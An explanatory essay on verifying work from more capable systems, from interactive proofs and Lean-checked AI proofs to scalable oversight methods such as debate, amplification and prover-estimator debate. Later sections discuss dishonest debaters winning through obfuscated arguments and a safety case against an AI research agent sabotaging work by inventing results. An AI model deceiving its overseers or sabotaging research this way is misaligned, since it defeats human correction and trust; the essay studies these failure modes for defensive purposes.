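In graph theory, a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same up to relabelling if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose six people at a party each know exactly two of the others. They might form one ring of six or two separate trios. Lists of who knows whom would look similar in both cases, but no renaming turns the ring into the trios.

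Anyone can see whether two graphs with six points are the same apart from the names of their points, but with 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to rename them. A powerful computer can prove that two such graphs are the same by supplying the right renaming, which the checker then follows line by line. But nobody knows a kind of short written proof that would work for every pair of graphs that are different.

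In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a conversation can do what a written proof apparently can't. A prover, which may have unlimited computing power, claims that the two graphs are different. The checker tests the claim in rounds:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and sends the prover the result.
3. The prover replies with the graph it thinks she chose.
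4. She compares the reply with her coin.

If the graphs are different, the prover can always work out which one she shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, and no amount of computing power can recover the coin toss. A prover with a false claim therefore guesses correctly half the time, and passes 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

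By the end, the checker has very good reason to believe that the graphs are different, but she still can't tell them apart as the prover can. Each reply only told her the result of her own coin toss. If a stranger gave her a shuffled copy of one of the graphs, she couldn't tell which one it came from. She also never had to trust the prover or estimate how clever it was. Her only advantage was that the prover couldn't see the coin. If it could have, it would have passed every round whether its claim was true or false.

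### How far questioning can go

Shafi Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff had introduced interactive proofs of this kind in 1985. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, established exactly which questions they can settle by proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions that a checker with limited time can settle, with a tiny chance of error, by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and the checker can be convinced of a "no" answer as well as a "yes". It also includes the question of who wins under perfect play in many board games, extended to boards of any size. In principle, a prover could convince a weak checker that the first player can force a win, even if the checker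 couldn't follow the strategy.

The method turns the question into a claim about a sum, then uses random numbers to catch a false claim. For example, the formula g(x, y) = x + 2xy gives 0, 0, 1 and 3 for the four combinations of 0 and 1. These values add up to 4, but a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 6.

The checker first asks for a formula in x alone that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is 4x. The prover needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so it offers 6x. She picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover must now defend a total of 30, but the true total is 20. She asks for a formula in y alone. The true one is 5 + 10y, but the prover needs values that add up to 30, so it offers 5 + 20y. She picks y = 3. The prover's formula gives 65, but her own calculation of g(5, 3) gives 35, so she rejects the claim.

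In each round, the false formula agreed with the true one only at 0, so the prover would have gone undetected only if the checker had picked 0. With 50 variables instead of two, the sum has more than a quadrillion terms, but the checker needs only 50 rounds and one calculation of her own. After each false claim, the prover almost always has to make another, until it makes one that she can test herself.

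The verifier can announce each random number after picking it, but the prover must not be able to predict that number when it commits to a formula. The method also requires a question precise enough to write as a formula, which rules out questions like whether a patient should have surgery. Debate extends interactive proofs to such questions by replacing the final calculation with a human judge.

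### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians had to decide whether to trust a computer's work long before they had AI systems. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to almost 2,000 arrangements of countries and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. Nobody could repeat the computer's part by hand.

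The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody had surveyed the whole proof of the four-colour theorem, so Tymoczko thought belief in it rested partly on running a machine, which is something like an experiment. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that included a genius named Simon. At first everyone could follow Simon's proofs, but later he announced results whose proofs were too long for anyone else, and the Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form and differs mainly in how much evidence people have that the computer is reliable.

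Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On that view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Mathematicians had also long relied on colleagues' calculations without repeating them. Teller may well be right about the word "proof", but an overseer still has to decide when to believe Simon.

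A 2016 proof suggests how a person might check an answer without understanding it. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether it is possible to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. It is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but impossible once 7,825 is included. Anyone with a computer can check the first claim, because the evidence is a single list of colours. The second claim requires ruling out every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825, and its proof took up 200 terabytes. The proof gives no general reason why the colouring first fails at 7,825 rather than elsewhere. But nobody has to trust the program that found the proof, because a separate and much simpler program can check the steps.

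### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and complete proofs. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes a small trusted kernel and proofs that users can export for independent checking. The kernel confirms that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Developers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

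People have used Lean to check proofs they did not fully understand. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified it "without fully understanding the proof" and needed to make only minor corrections.

The most dramatic case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified it as correct. They checked four things:

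- that the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis
- that the code compiles
- that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
- that several independent checkers accept the proof

The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also checked the work separately. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the official kernel accepted all 175,187 modules and that a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

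Within about a day, mathematicians therefore had excellent grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis, although apparently nobody could explain why it was true. Alpöge admitted that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians are now trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from AI models. By 22 November the draft ran to 265 pages and still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

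### The part a person still has to read

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what everyone thinks it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the Imperial College mathematician Kevin Buzzard, uses the example of Fermat's last theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could write this in two lines of Lean that look right but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

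That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. If the author required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, because no number meets both conditions and so there is nothing to prove.

Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, long before Alpöge proved it. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 extra lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of a theorem that classifies all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI system generated. Buzzard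 had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence would be weaker if the system that wrote the definitions could adjust them until the proof worked.

Formal checking can therefore overcome a huge gap in skill without closing a concept gap. If a system proved a theorem about objects that no human had ever defined, Lean could confirm every step, but people still wouldn't know what the system had proved.

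### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and an average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Fewer than half of the papers came with formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, and Xena reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed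 that the code proved more. Buzzard expected the rest of the code to pass his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had applied them systematically.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Infobae reports that outside experts found the mistake, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

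Three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of the remaining papers are wrong, because experts had read so few of them. Buzzard looked through 30 in number theory, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

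Experts also had trouble reading the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported a similar complaint from the number theorist Dongryul Kim about the model's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The result had spared Kim some technical difficulties in his own work, but the proof had not yet passed machine verification, and he did not know whether anybody understood it.

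A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not match the argument in the paper, as the Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code still contains a genuine solution. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the result is true is studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

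People can avoid that confusion if they also do the slower work. OpenAI says that when one of its earlier models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, outside mathematicians checked the proof themselves and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

### Judging by results

Outside mathematics, an overseer can sometimes ignore the reasoning and wait to judge an answer by its outcome. For example, a spectator who doesn't understand the moves in Go can still tell which of two programs is stronger from the final scores of enough games.

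Biologists have tested AI predictions of protein structure in much the same way. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which is hard to work out from the chain. In a regular competition called CASP, entrants predict the shapes of proteins before laboratories publish their measurements. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of the other entrants. The judges compared the predicted shapes with the measured ones and did not have to follow the network's calculations.

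Such comparisons are persuasive when there are many of them and each failure does little harm. A track record is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If a system fails disastrously once in 1,000 uses on average, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a disaster. It may also behave differently after the trials.

Some outcomes come too late to guide a decision. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. Researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971, when many of the daughters were in their teens or twenties. An overseer deciding whether to approve an AI-designed drug would have to wait a generation for such evidence, or approve the drug and discover any such harm only after it had affected patients.

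Other outcomes come soon enough to check an answer but can't be undone. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across much of northern Australia. The outcome showed that releasing the toads was a mistake, but by then nobody could remove them.

Interpreting an outcome may also require an expert. For the laboratory measurements in CASP, crystallographers often have to reconstruct a protein's shape from the pattern that X-rays make when they scatter off a crystal. Andrei Lupas and his colleagues in Germany had spent about ten years trying to do this for one protein when AlphaFold's prediction let them solve the structure in half an hour. The data still tested the prediction, because a badly wrong one would not have fitted the pattern. But only people who knew how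 to interpret the pattern could tell that the prediction fitted, so a layperson would have had to take their word for it.

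## Methods that break a question into steps a human can judge

Many questions have no formal proof for a computer to check, and their outcomes arrive too late to help judge the answer. Examples include which of two transit plans a city should choose this year and whether a business owner should sign a contract. An overseer who can't judge a whole answer to such a question may still be able to judge a small piece of it. Several methods of scalable oversight therefore divide the work so that she judges only small pieces. These methods choose the pieces differently, so they require different abilities from her.

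### Flaws that people can see once shown

In the simplest method, one model answers a question, another writes a critique of the answer, and a human reads both before judging the answer. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that humans had written to mislead.

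The human must be able to recognise a flaw once a critique points it out. If a summary says that a suspect fled on Tuesday, and the critique quotes the article as saying Thursday, any reader can confirm the error. But circling a tumour on an X-ray doesn't help a judge who hasn't been trained to see it.

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had proposed a broader version, recursive reward modelling, in 2018. People train a reward model, a program that predicts how they would rate an outcome, and then use its ratings to train an agent. If the outcomes are too complicated for people to rate alone, they use the same method to train helper agents for the easier job of assisting with the rating. Suppose an agent has to write a fantasy novel. A user can't read thousands of drafts, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar and a third describes how the characters develop.

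The user must be able to judge each helper's work and combine the reports into a fair verdict on the novel. She could plausibly do this for grammar, but it is harder to see how she would learn from three favourable reports that the book is dull.

### Debate

A critique can be wrong, and the human may not be able to tell. A third model could criticise the critique, and a fourth could criticise that. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this chain into a game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. After training, developers can use the models' answers without holding a debate.

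"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no reply, Bali wins. The models don't discuss beaches, prices or the weather in February, and this is by design. If either model had a better objection, it should have used it, so one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

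Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human with a fast computer program H that answers yes or no. In the formulas below, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

- If H answers alone, it can settle only questions that are easy to solve: H(q).
- If one model offers evidence x and H checks it, H can settle every question in NP, where a "yes" has a short proof: ∃x H(q, x).
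- If an opponent may reply with y, H can settle claims that some argument survives every reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).
- If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question (but no faster than some fixed power of it), perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover.

Counting primes shows how a judge with little skill can settle a large question. There are 18 primes between 1 and 64. Suppose one debater claims there are 19. The debater must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and its opponent picks the half where the count is wrong.

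| Range in dispute | Primes claimed in the two halves | Half the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

The first debater is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge works out that 51 = 3 × 17 and rejects the original claim. She has done a few additions and one division. With a billion numbers, the table would have 30 rows instead of six, and her work would be only slightly harder.

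### What a debate needs from its judge

The theorem assumes that the judge's final check is reliable. With people, Irving and colleagues' hopes depend on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they say experiments must test. Whether that claim holds depends partly on the judge.

The judge must first be able to settle the claim on which the debate ends. A later paper on debate gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another looks for faults. They argue about a function, then about one step in it, and finally about which version of a library the company's servers run. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program, but she needs a source that neither debater could have altered. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

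The judge in a debate must also accept what follows from the small fact she is asked to judge. Both debaters may assume something she thinks is false, and because the debate follows a single line of argument, neither may stop to persuade her. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, choosing better ones, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly.

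"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two debating programs took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the dishonest program had to choose its false digit at the start. When it could change its choice later, the honest program won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment tested a gap in information, since the judge could already interpret each pixel and did not have to learn a new concept.

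Missing concepts are more troubling. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. If one debater then denies that there is only one free functor, the judge can see from the form of the argument that the denial is wrong, even though she doesn't know what a functor is.

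This bridges a concept gap only while each term keeps one meaning. A debater who uses "stable" in one sense in the third statement and another in the ninth could build a false argument from steps that each look fine. Informal reasoning is full of terms whose meanings can shift like this. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes a more demanding hope, that the human ends up fully understanding why each answer people rely on is correct. A judge of the functor debate would not meet that standard, and no judge may be able to meet it when a system's reasons rest on ideas no human has.

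### Amplification

A debate follows one branch of an argument. Amplification tries to combine the results of many. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe, a human H answers a question with help from several copies of an agent X. She splits the question into smaller ones, passes each to a copy and puts the answers together. Developers then train X to give the answer that the human and her helpers gave, and repeat the process with the improved X:

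X ← train X to imitate Amplify(H, X)

At first X answers at random, so the human works alone and X learns her simplest answers. She can then use those answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in one step.

Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The human might ask which design serves more people, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and a copy of X can estimate construction costs by looking for similar projects. The human weighs the results, which also lets X learn her values, such as how much risk she would accept to save money.

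Amplification requires a person who can see how to divide a question and combine the answers, though she doesn't have to divide it well. If ten copies of X, the model being trained, do only slightly better together than one does alone, X can still learn from their combined answers. Christiano and colleagues note that organisations of people often outperform individuals. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for amplification, because a hospital employs both cardiologists and anaesthetists, while amplification may begin with many copies of someone with neither specialty.

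Their experiments cannot show whether people can do this, because no people took part. A hand-written program split the questions in five artificial tasks. In one, X had to work out where an item ends up after 64 items are shuffled the same way up to 63 times. The program splits the question of where an item is after 32 shuffles into where it is after 16 and where 16 more would take it from there. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A model can therefore need far fewer examples of how to split a problem than of correct answers to it, at least when a neat split exists.

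### An infinite bureaucracy

Christiano calls the ideal version of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person has a limited time to answer a question, and she can ask an oracle anything. The oracle immediately gives the answer she would have given to that question in the same circumstances, including access to an oracle. Each question therefore leads to another person with her own oracle. If everyone asks ten questions, there are a million people six levels below the first.

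*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the corresponding training procedure, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate a human who has access to the model. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) explains the related idea of factored cognition, which means splitting a difficult task into parts, each of which a human can solve in a manageable time. The research organisation Ought studied whether people can do this.

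HCH would be very useful if it gave the same results as one person thinking for a very long time. In the comments under Cotra's 2021 proposal for sandwiching, she and other researchers disagreed about whether it would.

### The business owner and the lawyer

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Someone who understood both would usually write a much better contract. Wentworth argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution, and he estimated an 80% chance that sandwiching has no general solution without a major conceptual advance.

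Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the owner could close the gap by studying the relevant law for a year. This would be impractical in ordinary life, but amplification offers some hope of getting the same benefit. Wentworth objected that amplification adds more people rather than giving one person more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. His argument required that an enormous team of copies of the owner, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, could draft a contract as well as an expert.

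Cotra illustrated the intuition with the example of a person choosing where to buy a house. With plenty of time, she would visit every neighbourhood and compare safety, prices and things to do. With many clones, she could send one to check a neighbourhood's safety and another to check its prices, then have others combine their reports. Wentworth said that HCH was more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which nobody thinks for long. Christiano's view was that one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will.

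The centuries of experience are good evidence that goodwill alone doesn't overcome the problem, but they are weaker evidence about an AI lawyer than Wentworth suggests. A human lawyer charges by the hour, so no owner can afford to ask her 10,000 questions about one contract. An AI system could answer all of them, though this would help only if the owner could tell which answers to believe.

The owner could divide up some of the work. A contract with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs of clauses, and a separate copy of him could check each pair for contradictions. If a loophole depends on five clauses together, there are about 75 million combinations, and a team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies could check them all. One copy will see the right five clauses, but he may not recognise the loophole, because he knows no more law than the other copies.

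A year of study is about 2,000 hours, or 8,000 sessions of 15 minutes. If 8,000 copies of a beginner each study for 15 minutes, they spend the same total time, but none of them gets past the first lesson. They can write each other notes, but the notes have to be short enough to read in one session and simple enough for a beginner. By her eleventh month, a law student has learned to notice an odd phrase because she has read hundreds of ordinary ones, and she probably couldn't put all of that into a note.

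Splitting a question into steps can therefore replace learning when the human judge lacks many facts or the results of a long search. It is much less clear that splitting can replace trained perception or a new concept.

### Ramanujan and the street of houses

In a 2019 forum post, Alex Zhu raised a harder version of the problem by asking whether HCH could match the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan often reached results through sudden insights that neither he nor anyone else could explain. Zhu cited a puzzle that a friend read to Ramanujan from a magazine. Houses on a street are numbered 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x?

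Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a chain of fractions inside fractions, that produced the solution for this street and every other street that has one. When his friend asked how he did it, he said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to mind.

HCH could solve the magazine's puzzle without any insight. The two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, so each of 451 people could take one street length n and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. The person with n = 288 would get 41,616, which is 204². The top person could then check the answer by adding up the house numbers on each side of number 204, which total 20,706 both times.

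But those 451 people would not find the continued fraction, because none of them would be looking for a pattern across streets. Someone higher in the tree could ask for a pattern, and a large enough tree could try every short formula. That works when a short formula exists and somebody can test it quickly. Zhu accepted that step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, as later mathematicians have done for most of them, but he doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

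An overseer often only needs to verify answers, so the HCH tree may not need to be as inventive as the system it supervises. The danger is in questions where the system's intuition is the only evidence. Suppose a system with a Ramanujan-like sense for chemistry says that a compound will prove toxic in 20 years. HCH can't check this prediction with arithmetic, as it could the answer to a puzzle about house numbers. If the system's reasons don't divide into questions that a person could answer, a million people working together couldn't check it either.

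Training might partly avoid this. Christiano and colleagues note that X can learn to treat a problem as a whole rather than copy the human's steps, so it may develop its own intuitions. But its training still rewards the answers that the human and her helpers reached. If they could never recognise the toxic compound, that training would not teach X to report it.

### When neither debater can find the mistake

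Debate has another problem that even an ideal judge would not solve. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as both judges and debaters. They fixed several weaknesses by changing the rules, but reported in *Debate update* that they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often argue for a false conclusion in steps that all looked sound. The fatal error was so hard to find that the honest debater couldn't show the judge where it was.

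In 1876, Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, the number Cole factored in 1903, is not prime, but his method did not reveal any factor. Suppose, for example, that two mathematicians had debated in 1880 whether the number is prime, and the dishonest one said it is. If he is wrong, it has a factor below its square root, which is about 12 billion. He divides the numbers up to 12 billion into ten equal ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

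Nine of these claims are true and one is false. Both debaters know this from Lucas, but neither knows which one is false. The honest debater has to attack one range and will probably pick the wrong one. Even if he picks the right one, he has to choose again, because the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more. After ten rounds they reach single numbers, and the honest debater has had about one chance in ten billion of reaching the factor. The judge divides 2⁶⁷ − 1 by whatever number they ended on, finds a remainder, and rules in favour of the false claim.

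A computer can now factor that number quickly. But for the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, quick tests can show that it isn't prime, while no known method on ordinary computers can find the factors in a reasonable time. The security of widely used encryption depends on this difficulty.

The judge in this debate did nothing wrong and had every skill her task required, but the debaters could not locate the error. The prime-counting debate worked because one debater could always tell which half contained the false number. A strong system may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why, much as an experienced mechanic might hear that an engine is faulty before finding the fault.

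An earlier solution avoids repeated splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. However, a debater has to write out its whole argument in a form that humans could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

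### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that still splits up the argument but no longer requires the honest side to find the error. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process for that subclaim until they reach the last one, which a human judges.

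In each round, the prover receives

weight × direction × (outcome − estimated probability)

where the direction is +1 if it called the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. In the last round, it comes from the human. In earlier rounds, it comes from a random draw based on the estimator's own figures for the next set of subclaims, which catches an estimator that contradicts itself. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

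In the debate about 2⁶⁷ − 1, the estimator and the prover both know that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but not which, so the estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says 90% is too low, and the human checks the whole range at once. Nine times in ten the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it loses 0.9, so on average it no longer gains anything from an obfuscated argument. The estimator only had to be honest about its uncertainty to achieve this.

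An honest prover with a true claim should still be able to win. If the estimator gives the claim too low an estimate, the prover says so. The estimator must then either accept the supporting subclaims, which contradicts its first estimate, or underestimate them too. Eventually it must either contradict itself or reach a last subclaim that a human can see is true. The weights increase each round so that this final gain outweighs earlier losses.

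The guarantee holds only if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument, so knowledge that it can't break down doesn't qualify. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. With 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and 50 of those would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 3,000 studies. But if exactly one step in a 300-step mathematical proof is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has only a 1 in 300 chance of being wrong while the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 300.

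The same is true of the claim that a number has no factor in any of ten ranges. If the number were prime, an honest prover could make the same argument the dishonest one made about 2⁶⁷ − 1, and the estimator could give the same reply. The protocol can't tell the two cases apart, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. An honest prover needs to find only one stable argument to win, but some true conclusions may not have one. The researchers suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the less exact ones.

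The result shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but it does not provide a way to train one, because the construction relies on already knowing the true answers. The estimator's size grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the prover can use only a few subclaims per round. The guarantee also concerns average rewards, so a judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in the first version of the main theorem.

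All of this can hold even when the human is a poor judge of the last subclaim, because the theorem treats her answer as the truth.

### What a safety case assumes about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. They had prover-estimator debate in mind. In their scenario, an AI company has an agent do AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. Each run lasts about 12 hours and replaces one to two weeks of human work. The risk is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

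The argument has four parts: training has made the agent good at the debate game, being good at the game means being mostly correct, continued training keeps it that way during use, and the setting can tolerate the few remaining errors. The human judges matter most for the second part.

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, so the developer must show only that judges don't make too many systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly treats the human as an oracle that a procedure can ask repeatedly and whose answer to each question is somewhat random. If judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading question leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more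 judges only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

People are too slow to judge every debate, so the developer would also train a model to predict their verdicts. This adds a second assumption, that the model's predictions add few systematic errors of their own.

Researchers could gather evidence for the first assumption from trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where they can compare verdicts with known answers. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that success there may not carry over to subjects without known answers. They also don't know how low the error rate would have to be. They leave out questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases about technical questions. Even so, they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

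They also raise a doubt that better judges would not remove. Some truths might be knowable only through rules of thumb that a system learns from many examples, and researchers' sense of which projects are promising may be an example. A debate might not establish such a truth even if every argument and reply were written out. Conversely, a debater might defend a false claim by defining a term differently in different subclaims. Some debate rules punish this inconsistency, but those of prover-estimator debate do not.

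Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to present them after development to justify deployment.

Evidence can also mislead even when each piece has passed its own check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving warn that debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that are not independent. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring a system safe. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 1 time in 1,000. If they all use the same faulty test, all three will be wrong 1 time in 10. A judge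 who examines each study separately might never learn that they share a test.

| Method | What the human must be able to do | Kind of gap that would violate this |
|---|---|---|
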